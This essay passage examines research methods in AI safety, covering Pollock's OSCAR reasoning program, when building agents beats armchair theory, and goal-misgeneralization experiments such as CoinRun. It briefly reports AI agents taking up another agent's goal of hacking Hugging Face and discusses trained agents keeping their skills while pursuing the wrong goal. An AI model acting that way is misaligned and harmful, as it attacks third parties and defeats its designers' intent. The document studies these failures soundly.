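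Computability theory had the further advantage that two very different definitions of computation, Turing's and Alonzo Church's, picked out exactly the same functions. This gave mathematicians good reason to think they had found the right concept. Definitions of agency have not converged in this way, and reasonable ones disagree even about whether a thermostat is an agent. Altair says that researchers in his field are still working out which mathematical objects they should study.

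The commenter aysja defended Altair with examples from physics. Albert Einstein used thought experiments to reach his account of simultaneity, as Galileo did for several of his basic concepts, and Erwin Schrödinger predicted that the hereditary material would be an aperiodic crystal before anyone knew the structure of DNA. aysja added that most experiments also lead nowhere, so a long list of forgotten theories does not show that theorising is a bad method. The critic answered that physicists trusted these ideas only after experiments had tested and corrected them. Both points can be true. The examples are good evidence that people can find important concepts by thinking, but much weaker evidence that they can tell which of their concepts are important without testing them.

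Altair's position was milder than his post suggested. In the comments he explained that by "experiments" he had not meant all contact with reality. He worries constantly about whether his assumptions are realistic, and he wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. After a little over three years he does not have one yet, so there is nothing to test. This is a reasonable account of the early stages of a theory, but it gives outsiders no way to tell whether the theory is developing slowly or not at all.

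Later evidence also counts against his claim about current models. Levine reports that by May 2026 AI systems could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about sixteen hours, succeeding about half the time. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents got the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face from another AI agent, not a human, and adopted it. Altair might reply that these are still not the powerful agents he has in mind. He would then need to say what would count as one, so that others could recognise it when it appeared.

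His example of instrumental convergence is a harder case for him than the theorems about FairBot. The fraction of AI systems that will seek power depends on what companies build and how they train it. Even if someone knew a training algorithm exactly, the quickest way to find out what it produces might be to run it. The philosopher John Pollock thought that even a theory of rational belief should run as a program.

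A proof does not show whether a real system meets its assumptions. Two language-model agents that read each other's instructions are not FairBots, because they do not search for proofs. They are not modal agents either, because rewording the instructions can change what they do. Levine describes a theorem that agents which cope well with many changes to their surroundings must have a causal model of those surroundings. Applying it to a given agent requires checking that the agent does cope well. Theorems about agents that accept shutdown also have assumptions that need checking. To find out whether a trained agent has preferential gaps, a researcher could offer it a choice between the egg and the album many times, then add a dollar to the egg and see whether its choices change. The researcher would also have to check that the agent remembers what it has turned down, because the policy that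 protects it from the money pump depends on that memory.

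## Turning a theory of rational belief into a program

The American philosopher John Pollock (1940–2009) held almost the opposite view to Altair's. He thought philosophers should turn their theories into programs, and from the 1980s until his death he worked on OSCAR, a program he designed to reason as his theory of rational belief says one should. In 1995 he wrote that "the implementability of a theory of rationality is a necessary condition for its correctness" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The OSCAR Project*).

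His position combines three claims, which need different kinds of support:

- A theory of rationality is correct only if a program could carry it out.
- To show conclusively that a theory can be the basis of a rational agent, someone has to build the agent.
- Philosophers cannot reliably test a theory by sitting and thinking about examples. On the OSCAR website, Pollock wrote that people can handle only fairly simple examples in this way, and that they often misjudge even those. He concluded that the only real test is to run the theory on complex examples.

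A proof can show that a theory cannot be implemented, so someone who accepts that a correct theory must be implementable may still see no need to build anything. In 1936 Alonzo Church proved that no procedure can decide in every case whether a sentence of first-order logic (the logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not") follows from given premises. Therefore, no program can be the perfect logician that many theories of rationality assume.

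Whether a theory has to be implementable also depends on its purpose. If the theory tells an agent how to reason, it has a serious fault if no agent could follow it. If it only sets a standard for measuring how far real reasoners fall short, it might be correct even if nobody could meet it. Pollock used both sorts of notion. He called a belief justified if it survives the reasoning the agent has done so far, and warranted if it would survive all possible relevant reasoning. OSCAR works out which beliefs are justified. According to Prakken and Horty, in *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument*, he had to define a new standard of adequacy for such programs, because no program that runs in a practical time can match the ideal.

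### Reasons and defeaters

OSCAR reasons by constructing arguments, and each step in an argument uses a reason. A conclusive reason guarantees its conclusion, as "it is cold and wet" guarantees "it is wet". A defeasible reason supports its conclusion, but further information can cancel the support. If something looks red, that is a defeasible reason to believe it is red.

Pollock thought that all interesting reasoning outside mathematics has defeasible steps. Someone who believes their car is where they left it an hour ago is assuming that parked cars usually stay put. He gave OSCAR general defeasible reasons for perception, memory, induction and the persistence of facts over time. He also gave it the statistical syllogism, by which if most Fs are Gs and this thing is an F, OSCAR has a defeasible reason to believe that it is a G.

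A defeater cancels the support that a reason gives to a conclusion. *Justification and Defeat* (Pollock, 1994) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the conclusion is false, such as a reliable friend's statement that a thing that looks red to you is blue. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the original reason supports the conclusion. If you learn that red lamps are shining on the thing, you no longer have a good reason to think that it is red, but you have not gained a reason to think that it isn't, since red things also look red in red light. Only defeasible steps can have defeaters, because nobody can rationally accept the premises of a conclusive step and reject its conclusion.

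When two equally good arguments rebut each other, as when Smith says it is raining and the equally reliable Jones says it is sunny, OSCAR believes neither conclusion. Some AI researchers defended programs that pick one conclusion at random, arguing that an agent has to do something. Pollock replied that they had confused deciding what to believe with deciding what to do. An agent with equal evidence for two picnic sites may as well choose one at random. But if a doctor's evidence is equally divided between two mild diseases, and treating the wrong one would do great harm, the doctor should wait. A program that had already chosen its beliefs at random could not distinguish these cases.

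This principle, which Pollock calls collective defeat, also gives his answer to the lottery paradox. A fair lottery has a million tickets and exactly one will win. Each ticket has a 99.9999 per cent chance of losing, so by the statistical syllogism there is a good reason to believe that ticket 1 will lose, and an equally good one for every other ticket. But these beliefs cannot all be true. Write $R$ for "exactly one ticket will win" and $T_i$ for "ticket $i$ will win". Then, for any ticket $i$ out of $n$,

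$$R,\ \neg T_1,\ \dots,\ \neg T_{i-1},\ \neg T_{i+1},\ \dots,\ \neg T_n \ \vdash\ T_i$$

The reasons for thinking that all the other tickets will lose therefore together give a reason for thinking that ticket $i$ will win. Pollock holds that an argument is as strong as its weakest part, so this reason is as strong as the reason for thinking that it will lose. The arguments defeat one another, and OSCAR concludes only that each ticket is very unlikely to win.

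Henry Kyburg, who devised the lottery paradox, thought it reasonable to believe of any single ticket that it will lose. Pollock objected that someone who is justified in believing this should refuse to buy the ticket whatever the prize. If a ticket costs a dollar and has a one-in-a-million chance of winning a billion dollars, it is worth a thousand dollars on average, and refusing it would be foolish. Pollock's objection assumes that people who believe something must act as if they could not be wrong, which Kyburg need not accept.

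### The witness who says he is not credible

OSCAR needs a rule for deciding which conclusions to believe, given all the arguments and defeaters. Pollock revised this rule several times over his career, though his account of reasons and defeaters hardly changed.

Prakken and Horty describe Pollock's 1987 rule as one that labels arguments "in" or "out" at a series of levels. An argument is self-defeating if one of its steps defeats another, and self-defeating arguments are out at every level. All other arguments are in at level 0. At each later level, any of these other arguments is in if no argument that was in at the previous level defeats it. We should believe an argument's conclusion if the argument is in at every level from some level onwards.

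Suppose Tweety is a penguin. One argument is that Tweety can fly because most birds can. A second is that Tweety cannot fly because most penguins can't, and a third is that facts about birds in general are no guide to Tweety because he is a penguin. At level 1 the first two arguments are out, since each rebuts the other. The third has no defeater, so it stays in and keeps the first argument out at every later level. The second is therefore back in from level 2 onward, and we believe that Tweety cannot fly.

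The rule gives a much stranger result for a witness, John, who says that he is not credible and also says that the suspect hit the victim:

1. John says that he is not credible. (Given)
2. John is not credible. (Defeasibly, from 1)
3. John's saying something is no reason to believe it. (Conclusively, from 2)
4. John says that the suspect hit the victim. (Given)
5. The suspect hit the victim. (Defeasibly, from 4)

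Steps 2 and 5 both rely on John's word, so step 3 undercuts both of them.

| Argument | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above | Believe the conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweety can fly, because most birds can | In | Out | Out | No |
| Tweety cannot fly, because most penguins can't | In | Out | In | Yes |
| Facts about birds in general are no guide to Tweety | In | In | In | Yes |
| John is not credible (steps 1 and 2) | In | In | In | Yes |
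| John's word is no reason to believe anything (steps 1 to 3) | Out | Out | Out | No |
| The suspect hit the victim (steps 4 and 5) | In | In | In | Yes |

Step 3 undercuts step 2, so the argument from step 1 to step 3 is self-defeating and therefore out at every level. No other argument defeats steps 2 and 5. We are therefore supposed to believe both that John is not credible and that the suspect hit the victim, for which we have only John's word. Yet we may not conclude that his word is worthless, although this follows conclusively from something we believe.

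The rule that Pollock published in 1994 and 1995 works with single conclusions. It labels some of them "undefeated" and some of them "defeated", under three conditions:

- Every given fact is undefeated.
- A conclusion is undefeated exactly when everything it was directly inferred from is undefeated and all its defeaters are defeated.
- A conclusion is defeated exactly when something it was directly inferred from is defeated or one of its defeaters is undefeated.

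Pollock calls this labeling a partial status assignment because it may leave some conclusions without a label. We consider only the maximal assignments, where adding another label would break a condition. There may be several, and we should believe a conclusion only if it is labeled undefeated in all of them.

Suppose that step 2 is undefeated. Step 3 follows conclusively from it and has no defeaters, so step 3 is undefeated too. But step 3 undercuts step 2, so step 2 is defeated. Suppose instead that step 2 is defeated. Step 3 is then defeated too, because it depends on step 2. Step 2 is now supported by a given fact and its only defeater is defeated, so step 2 is undefeated. Since both labels lead to a contradiction, steps 2 and 3 get neither.

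Step 5 can be undefeated only if step 3 is defeated, and defeated only if step 3 is undefeated. Step 3 has no label, so step 5 has none either. The only maximal assignment labels only steps 1 and 4, and we no longer believe on John's word that the suspect hit the victim.

Pollock's own example has the same structure. Robert says that the elephant beside him looks pink, but everyone knows that he becomes unreliable near pink elephants. Pollock first required every conclusion to have a label, but found that no assignment of labels was possible in such cases, so he allowed some conclusions to go unlabeled.

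Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, recalls that a different example originally led him to look for a new rule. Suppose you know about a lottery with a million tickets only from a newspaper. The conclusions of the form "ticket $i$ will lose" together imply that no ticket will win, which contradicts the newspaper. Under his old rule, this was enough to stop you believing the report, so nobody could ever learn from a newspaper that there was a fair lottery. Under the new rule, each maximal assignment labels one of the million conclusions defeated and the rest undefeated. The argument against the newspaper needs all of them, so it is defeated in every assignment, and you can still believe the report.

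The two accounts differ on whether the 1987 rule included the ban on self-defeating arguments. Prakken and Horty include it, and with the ban the rule handles the newspaper example correctly. In 1994 Pollock described his earlier rule without the ban, and treated the ban as a later repair that also failed.

### Circles of witnesses

Suppose Albert says Bob is unreliable and Bob says Albert is unreliable. Albert also says the suspect hit the victim, while another witness, Donald, says he did not. Under the 1994 rule, some maximal assignments make Albert's account undefeated and Donald's defeated, and others do the reverse, so we believe neither, which seems right.

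When Carole is added, Albert says that Bob is unreliable, Bob says that Carole is, and Carole says that Albert is. If Albert's charge stands, Bob's fails, so Carole's stands and Albert's fails. Assuming that Albert's charge fails leads to a contradiction in the same way, so none of the three charges gets a label. Albert's account of the attack cannot be labelled undefeated, because that would require Carole's charge to be defeated. It can consistently be labelled defeated if Donald's account is labelled undefeated. This is the only maximal assignment, so we are to believe Donald. Whether we believe him therefore depends on whether the circle of accusers around Albert has two members or three.

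In 1994 Pollock wrote that the length of a circle should make no difference, and he thought allowing gaps had solved the problem. It had, for simpler cases that involve nobody like Donald. By 2001 he had noticed that the rule arrives at its result differently for odd and even circles, which he wrote "has always bothered me". He changed the rule again in one of his last papers, *A Recursive Semantics for Defeasible Reasoning* (2009).

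Not everyone thinks he needed to. Bench-Capon, in *Dilemmas and Paradoxes*, treats even circles as dilemmas and odd circles as paradoxes. Two witnesses who accuse each other leave two coherent stories, since either might be the reliable one, but three who accuse each other in a circle leave none. If this difference matters, a rule may reasonably treat the two cases differently, although it still seems odd that Donald gains from it.

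Martin Caminada found another problem in 2005. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so two arguments with contradictory conclusions can be combined into an argument for any conclusion. Pollock knew this, but he thought that at least one of the two arguments would always be defeated, which would defeat the combined argument too. Caminada showed that this is not always true if both arguments rely on witnesses like John.

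For example, suppose John and Mary each say that they themselves are not credible. John also says that the suspect hit the victim, and Mary says that he did not. Neither statement about the attack can get a label, because each depends on a witness whose credibility has no label. From these contradictory statements one can infer that it will not rain tomorrow. This conclusion gets no label either, but it rebuts the weather forecast, which can be undefeated only if all its defeaters are defeated. The disagreement between John and Mary therefore stops us believing the forecast. Caminada, in *Contamination in Formal Argumentation Systems*, points out that a conflict between two arguments should not affect unrelated ones, and that several existing systems let it do so.

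### How the errors came to light

All these errors appear in examples that a patient person can work through with pencil and paper. Pollock does not say in his 1994 paper that running OSCAR revealed any of them, and neither do Prakken and Horty in their review. He may have noticed some of them while programming and then looked for the smallest example to publish. But Caminada's example did not come from Pollock, and it appeared about ten years after Pollock had put the rule into OSCAR.

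Another revision also came from examples that Pollock could judge without a computer. In 1995 he held that a defeater weaker than the argument it attacks has no effect at all. By 2001 he had changed his mind because of two imaginary lotteries. In both, ticket 1 has one chance in a million of winning. One lottery has ten tickets, and each of the others has about one chance in nine. The other has 10,000 tickets, and each of the others has about eleven chances in a million. The direct reason for believing that ticket 1 will lose is equally strong in both. In the small lottery, the opposing argument relies on steps with a probability of about 0.889, so it is comparatively weak. In the large lottery those steps have a probability of 0.999989, and the opposing argument is almost as strong as the argument it attacks. It seems wrong to be just as confident about ticket 1 in the large lottery as in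 the small one. Pollock concluded that an argument of strength $x$, opposed by one of strength $y$, justifies its conclusion to the degree

$$J(x,y) = \begin{cases} x-y & \text{if } y < x \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In 2002, Pollock used this idea in a semantics, a rule for working out the status of each conclusion. Five years later, in a passage that Prakken and Horty quote from his chapter *Defeasible Reasoning*, he said that this semantics or a minor variation of it might be correct, but that he had "not yet implemented it in OSCAR". Prakken and Horty say that he always implemented his theories of defeasible reasoning, and he may have intended to implement this one too. But he had found fault with his old theory, worked out a new one and published it before he ran it.

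This history supports Pollock's claim that armchair judgement is unreliable. He was an expert who had thought about these problems for decades, yet he was repeatedly wrong about cases involving three or four witnesses. But he and others also found those mistakes from the armchair. A program can work out what a rule implies for an example, but someone has to decide whether the implication is acceptable. Pollock wrote in 2001 that the "ultimate test" of a semantics is whether it agrees with human intuitions about correct reasoning. Running OSCAR on a circle of three witnesses would show that it believes Donald, a result that Bench-Capon might accept but Pollock would not.

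OSCAR was more useful for working out the consequences of a rule than for judging them. Each added conclusion at least doubles the number of possible labellings, so twenty conclusions give more than a million, and Pollock needed a quicker method than checking them all. OSCAR starts from the given facts and labels the conclusions they settle. When it can go no further, it picks a conclusion, tries both labels and discards choices that lead to a contradiction. The definition of "maximal partial status assignment" does not include such a procedure, and a philosopher who was not writing a program would probably not have looked for one.

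Pollock's treatment of the paradox of the preface shows how he used OSCAR. An author has good reasons for every claim in a book, but almost any book of its length contains a mistake, which seems to be a reason to doubt each claim. If this reasoning were sound, it would also undermine nearly everything we learn from books or by looking. Pollock argued that the preface differs from the lottery paradox. If all the other tickets in a lottery lose, the remaining ticket must win, but if all the other claims in a book are true, the remaining claim is no more likely to be false. The full network of arguments would not fit on a page, so he worked through a version with three claims by hand. He then printed OSCAR's run on the same version, which found a single assignment, with all three claims undefeated, as he had already worked out. This was a useful check on his algebra and code, but the example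 was not as complex as he had said a real test required.

A program could do more if someone first stated a general condition that any acceptable rule must meet. Caminada's condition, that a conflict should not affect unrelated conclusions, would work well. A computer could generate thousands of small networks of arguments, apply the rule to each and report those where the rule breaks the condition, so nobody would need an intuition about each network. It might well have found the case of John and Mary, which has only eight conclusions besides the given facts.

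OSCAR correctly implemented Pollock's 1994 rule, even though the rule had faults that were found later. A theory can be ruled out because it cannot be implemented, but one that can be implemented may still be wrong in simple cases. The program also did not make the theory fully precise for other researchers. Pollock's theory had an algorithmic description but no formal account of what an argument is, which made it hard to compare with rival theories. Thurbon, Foo and Vo (2005) supplied that account in *Semantics for a theory of defeasible reasoning*. Mathematicians had meanwhile proved that Pollock's 1994 rule is equivalent to one of the standard rules in the field, and that his 1987 rule is equivalent to another when there are no self-defeating arguments.

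### Planning, and how far OSCAR got

Pollock's strongest argument for taking implementation seriously concerns planning. A conventional planning program searches for plans that would achieve a goal and, given unlimited time, would list every plan that works and no others. On the OSCAR website, Pollock says that an agent in a complex environment cannot do this.

Roughly, a plan works only if nothing interferes with it, including the agent's other plans. Before listing a plan as a solution, the program must establish that no interference follows from the information it has. Church's result implies that no procedure can always confirm that something does not follow. Pollock therefore made planning defeasible. OSCAR assumes that a plan will work and will not interfere with its other plans, and gives up the assumption if it finds a reason to.

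Pollock also objected to the rule that an agent should choose the plan with the highest expected value. Plans differ in scope, and a new plan can affect the value of plans already adopted, so comparing them one at a time gives the wrong answer. An agent such as a rover exploring an unknown planet could not search through every combination of plans to find the best. Pollock proposed that it should keep one master plan and revise it whenever it finds a change that raises the plan's expected value.

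If the argument about listing solutions is sound, it rules out a whole class of planners, which a failed program could not have done. The argument supports Pollock's claim that a theory of rationality has to be implementable, at least if it is meant to guide real agents, but he did not need to build a planner to make the argument.

His claim that only building is conclusive remains largely untested. In *OSCAR* (2008), Pollock described the program as a "fully implemented architecture" for a cognitive agent. It could construct plans, and it could reason defeasibly in first-order logic, which Pollock said no earlier program of its kind had done. The Stanford Encyclopedia shows it proving that there is something such that, if it is a bird, everything is a bird. (Any object will do if everything is a bird, and otherwise any non-bird will.) This is one of the hardest exercises in a well-known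 logic textbook, and OSCAR solved it in less than a tenth of a second.

Pollock eventually wanted to build an artificial person, and OSCAR remained far from that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two main limits. OSCAR works in elementary logic, which has no direct way to express reasoning about what is necessary or what somebody believes. Pollock also developed it on fairly simple paradoxes. It is unclear how OSCAR could represent Newcomb's problem, in which a player chooses between boxes after someone has predicted the choice, or paradoxes that involve infinitely many steps, although some people reason about both. Work on OSCAR stopped for a time after Pollock's death. Kevin O'Neill has since got the program running again, and the encyclopedia describes early planning experiments with it as promising.

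## Deciding whether to build an agent

Most people who want to test a claim about agents have less time than Pollock, who spent decades on OSCAR. Before they start programming, they have to judge whether they are likely to learn something from a working agent that they would miss with a quicker method, and whether it would change what they do next.

### What building adds

Programmers have to fill gaps that are easy to overlook in prose. A theorist can write that an agent abandons a plan when something better comes along, but a programmer also has to decide how often the agent looks for something better, how much better it has to be, and what happens to a half-finished action. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman (2021), in *The computational philosophy*, argue that devising and coding models instils good philosophical habits, and noticing such gaps is presumably one of them. They also hold that simulations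 are better than thought experiments for some philosophical purposes. One reason is that a person can trace a dispute among three witnesses by hand, but not the 200 million moves that a game-playing agent may make while it learns.

In *Artificial Life as Philosophy*, Dennett (1994) presented artificial life, the attempt to produce lifelike behaviour in programs and robots, as a way of doing philosophy. In *Cog as a Thought Experiment*, Dennett (1995) told a group of roboticists that they were doing philosophy without realising it. He argued that a robot can surprise its builder, while a philosopher's imaginary case can surprise only its audience, because in it the batteries never run flat and everyone does what the theory expects. One of the roboticists, Maja Mataric, had shown a film of her robots flocking around the laboratory, although they had no representation of what they were doing.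 One such film is enough to refute the claim that creatures need some idea of a flock to form one.

Dennett also borrowed Valentino Braitenberg's rule that it is much easier to work out what a machine will do if you built its insides than to work out its insides by watching it. This advantage mostly disappears when the agent is a trained neural network. Its makers choose the training procedure, but the procedure sets the numbers that determine what the agent does, so they may have to study the agent as if somebody else had built it.

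When a demonstration fails, roboticists tend to adjust the robot or try something easier until they find something it can do. Dennett saw nothing wrong with this. The practice doesn't undermine a claim that something is possible, but it would undermine a claim about how often it happens.

Bedau (1998), in *Philosophical Content and Method of Artificial Life*, likewise welcomed "computational thought experiments" as a new method for philosophy. Di Paolo, Noble and Bullock (2000) were more guarded, arguing in *Simulation models as opaque thought experiments* that a simulation's consequences follow from its premises, but not in an obvious way. Anyone who reads about the money pump can see why the agent with circular preferences ends up poorer, whereas someone who runs a simulation sees only that something happened. The cause may be the theory, an incidental choice such as the size of the simulated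 world, or a bug. Someone has to explain the simulation before it can be used to learn much about anything else.

Šešelja makes a related point about agent-based models, which simulate many interacting individuals. She argues that highly idealised models, when first proposed, typically explain only how something could logically happen, and that even this explanation is opaque.

### The agent that ran past the coin

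The claim that a trained agent may stay competent while pursuing the wrong goal began as an argument, and other people later built agents that behaved this way. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues focused mainly on mesa-optimizers, which are trained models that search through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective represented inside them. They argued that this objective could agree with the designers' objective in training but differ from it in new situations, where the system would keep its abilities but pursue the wrong goal.

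They illustrated this with an agent that learns to find its way through mazes in which every door is red. Its reward is

$$O_{\text{base}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if it reaches a door} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad O_{\text{alt}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if it reaches something red} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where the designers use $O_{\text{base}}$, but $O_{\text{alt}}$ gives the same number in every training maze. No amount of practice in these mazes can favour one over the other. Put the agent in a maze with blue doors and some other red objects, and it might go to a door or to something red.

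A reader can check all of this in a few minutes. It shows that training leaves the goal undetermined, but not which goal a real network would learn or whether the network would still be good at mazes.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found out by training agents. Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, an arcade-style game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, and nothing else earns a reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agent, a neural network that saw only the picture on the screen, trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps, which took about 30 hours on a graphics processor. The researchers then moved the coin to random places within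 the agent's reach.

The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores coins will hit some by accident, so the researchers also calculated how often such an agent would touch an invisible coin. The trained agent missed the coin less often than this baseline implied, so it may not have been completely indifferent to it. When they placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, agents became much better at pursuing it.

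The researchers then tried to explain what the agent had learned. Running to the right, to the wall and to the coin all look the same in training, so they made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and carried on through it every time, which suggests that it had learned to move right. But the network's critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the learning, gave its highest values at the wall, and the presence of a coin made no detectable difference in 950 test images. The critic and the part of the agent that chose its actions had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

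Nobody could have inferred that from the example of the red doors. Building the agent also settled a question the argument had left open, because ordinary training did produce a competent agent with the wrong goal, and did so repeatedly when the researchers restarted training with different random numbers. Both papers are now mainly of historical interest, and CoinRun is a very simple world by current standards, but people still use the coin to explain the problem. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) retells the story with an agent that has learned to "go to the end of the level", though the permeable wall suggests that even this is not quite what the agent had learned.

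### What later researchers found

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained a similar agent and tested it on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. A program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and ducking right got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent's lead of 3.63 points could easily have come from avoiding monsters and holes rather than from seeking the coin. When they watched the trained agent play, they saw it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

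The researchers' proprietary method raised the coin-collection rate to 71.70 per cent after a human had picked the right goal from two candidates. They call this a more than fourfold improvement because the new agent beats the random program by 16.20 points, while the old one beat it by 3.63. But the new agent collected only about a fifth more coins than the old one. Anyone planning such an experiment should choose the baseline before seeing the results.

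Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found the same failure in an agent that another team had built for a different purpose. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and had learned to do so by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent kept following it and lost more and more points, even though it could observe its own rewards. When they instead flipped its view upside down, it got stuck. Getting stuck was a failure of ability, whereas the agent that followed the bad partner was still capable but pursued the wrong goal.

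Three years later, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved that this can happen, and the core of the proof is short enough to do by hand. Let $\alpha$ be the fraction of training levels in which the intended goal and the substitute come apart, and scale the rewards so that the total for any level lies between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the substitute everywhere loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on these, so

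$$\text{average loss in training} \;\leq\; (1-\alpha)\times 0 + \alpha \times 1 \;=\; \alpha$$

Training is never perfect. If it can stop at any agent whose score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, and $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, it may stop at this one. For example, if the coin is out of place in 1 level in 100, an agent that never looks for coins can still score 99 per cent.

The theorem does not show that training will stop there, so they also trained agents in three simple grid worlds. In two of them, agents pursued the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of the training levels separated the two goals. In the third, 1 per cent was enough to prevent this. The percentage needed evidently depends on the environment, and the 2 per cent that had worked in CoinRun does not apply generally.

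They also tested a remedy in which an adversary keeps choosing the levels where the agent's regret is highest. Regret is the gap between the agent's score on a level and the best possible score. If the agent ignores the cheese in a maze and always runs to the corner, the adversary will put the cheese somewhere else. In their main setting the agent can see the whole level, so some way of playing has zero regret on every level. An agent whose worst regret is within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore scores on average at most $\varepsilon$ below the best possible on any mixture of levels, including mixtures unlike its training.

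Real adversaries did less well. They mostly helped, but they could not find enough informative levels when those were too rare. In a world of keys and chests, one version did worse than ordinary training. It estimated regret by comparing the agent's current score with its best score so far on the same level, and the agent seldom got a good score by luck on the levels that mattered. The proof assumes that the adversary knows the regret exactly, so only trying to build an adversary was likely to expose this weakness.

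### What building costs

People's time is usually the main resource needed to build an agent, and explaining a surprising result can take as long as producing it. A CoinRun training run needed about 30 hours of processor time, but six people shared the work of designing and running the experiments, altering the games, and writing up the results.

Builders also have to make choices that the theory does not dictate. Langosco and colleagues chose a particular learning algorithm and a network with no memory of earlier frames, and made each episode end when the agent touched the coin. Hubinger and colleagues' argument requires none of these choices. If the agent had gone straight for the coin, a defender of the argument could have blamed the result on any of them, perhaps correctly.

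People also tend to replace their original question with one they can build an agent to answer. Hubinger and colleagues insist that whether something is an optimizer depends on its internal workings, not its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues studied behaviour, and say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization. They had also proposed a formal definition of the failure, in which an agent scores badly but its actions are more probable if it has some goal than if it mechanically follows fixed responses. Calculating those probabilities for a large environment is impractical, so they did it in a 20-by-20 grid, using paths generated by simple rules to imitate each kind of failure. The definition sorted the paths correctly, but nobody applied it to the CoinRun agent.

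The definition also requires a "low" reward without saying how low. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes comparing an agent with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. Without an agent in CoinRun, nobody gets the coin and the score is zero, so even an agent that misses most coins does better. By this standard, the agent with the wrong goal did no harm, so the experiment is poor evidence about catastrophes. The agent that followed a bad partner around the spheres comes closer to a catastrophe, since it would usually have scored 0 or 1 by doing nothing.

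Finally, building a better agent to study it may show others how to build one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used adversarial training, which other researchers had already promoted as a way to make agents learn faster and cope with more situations. They repeat a warning that such techniques could make matters worse if they strengthen an agent's abilities without correcting its goal. But they hope that a more capable system would also be a better adversary, and so better at finding the levels that expose a wrong goal. A maze-running mouse reveals very little that would help others build capable agents, but the risk grows with the agent's ability.

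### Cheaper substitutes

A hand trace is the obvious place to start. It works when the rule is explicit and the case is small, as with the red doors. It often shows that a claim is ambiguous before anyone has spent money on building an agent, but it cannot show what a learning algorithm will tend to learn.

A machine-checked proof is worth the trouble when people agree on the premises but doubt that the conclusion follows, as they might when told that two FairBots cooperate. Checking the inequality for $\alpha$ by computer would be a waste of time because nobody doubts it. A sceptic would want to know whether real training produces such an agent.

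A toy model can answer that sort of question with little effort. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a grid world to collect apples and avoid monsters, using shields that each destroy one monster. The training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present, so shields were useful throughout. When the agent played for 200 steps, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters had gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which had experienced the period without monsters, did not. The two agents differed only in the length of their training episodes, so the result is much easier to explain than the behaviour of the CoinRun agent. However, a toy model's result may depend on what the designer left out.

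Sometimes a suitable system already exists. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which it asked a user for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluated an expression. When asked for 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher replied "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after the user had told it. This experiment required no further training. However, researchers who use an existing system usually cannot retrain it with one thing changed.

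### A calculation

The choice among these methods depends on how likely each is to change what somebody does next. Suppose a team has a plan that rests on a claim about agents, and a result that changed the plan would save 40 person-weeks. If a method costs $c$ weeks and has a probability $p$ of changing the plan, its expected net gain in weeks is

$$40p - c$$

The figures below are invented to illustrate the method.

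| Method | Cost (weeks) | Chance of changing the plan | Expected saving (weeks) | Net gain (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand trace | 0.5 | 10% | 4 | 3.5 |
| Toy agent | 6 | 30% | 12 | 6 |
| Full system | 60 | 50% | 20 | −40 |

The full system would not be worth building even if it were certain to change the plan, because it takes 60 weeks and would save only 40. It would be a better choice than the toy agent only if changing the plan saved more than 270 weeks.

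The toy agent's lead over the hand trace is much less secure. It disappears if the toy's chance of changing the plan falls from 30 per cent to below about 24 per cent, a drop of roughly a fifth. The other estimates would have to be wrong by a larger proportion to remove the lead. The toy would have to take 8.5 weeks instead of 6, or a changed plan would have to save only 27.5 weeks instead of 40, or the hand trace would need a chance of just over 16 per cent instead of 10. The ranking therefore depends most on the chance that the toy agent changes the plan, which is also hard to estimate. A team can use past projects to estimate how long the work will take, but it has little evidence for how much a result will surprise it.

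It helps to write down beforehand which results would change the plan and how. If nobody can name such a result, $p$ is close to zero and the team should not build an agent for this reason.

The team can combine methods by doing the hand trace first and building the toy agent only if the trace changes nothing. This takes $0.5 + 0.9 \times 6 = 5.9$ weeks on average. If the toy would reveal everything that the trace would, this approach still saves 12 weeks, for a net gain of 6.1, which is barely better than building the toy at once. If the toy still has a 30 per cent chance of changing something after a trace that changes nothing, because the two methods find different problems, the net gain rises to 8.9 weeks.

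The calculation so far assumes that every change of plan is an improvement. Suppose that 5 of the toy's 30 percentage points come from misleading results, each of which wastes 40 weeks instead of saving them. The net gain is then $0.25 \times 40 - 0.05 \times 40 - 6 = 2$ weeks, which is less than the gain from a reliable hand trace. The decision to build therefore depends partly on how far a result ought to change anyone's mind.

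### Agents too dangerous to build

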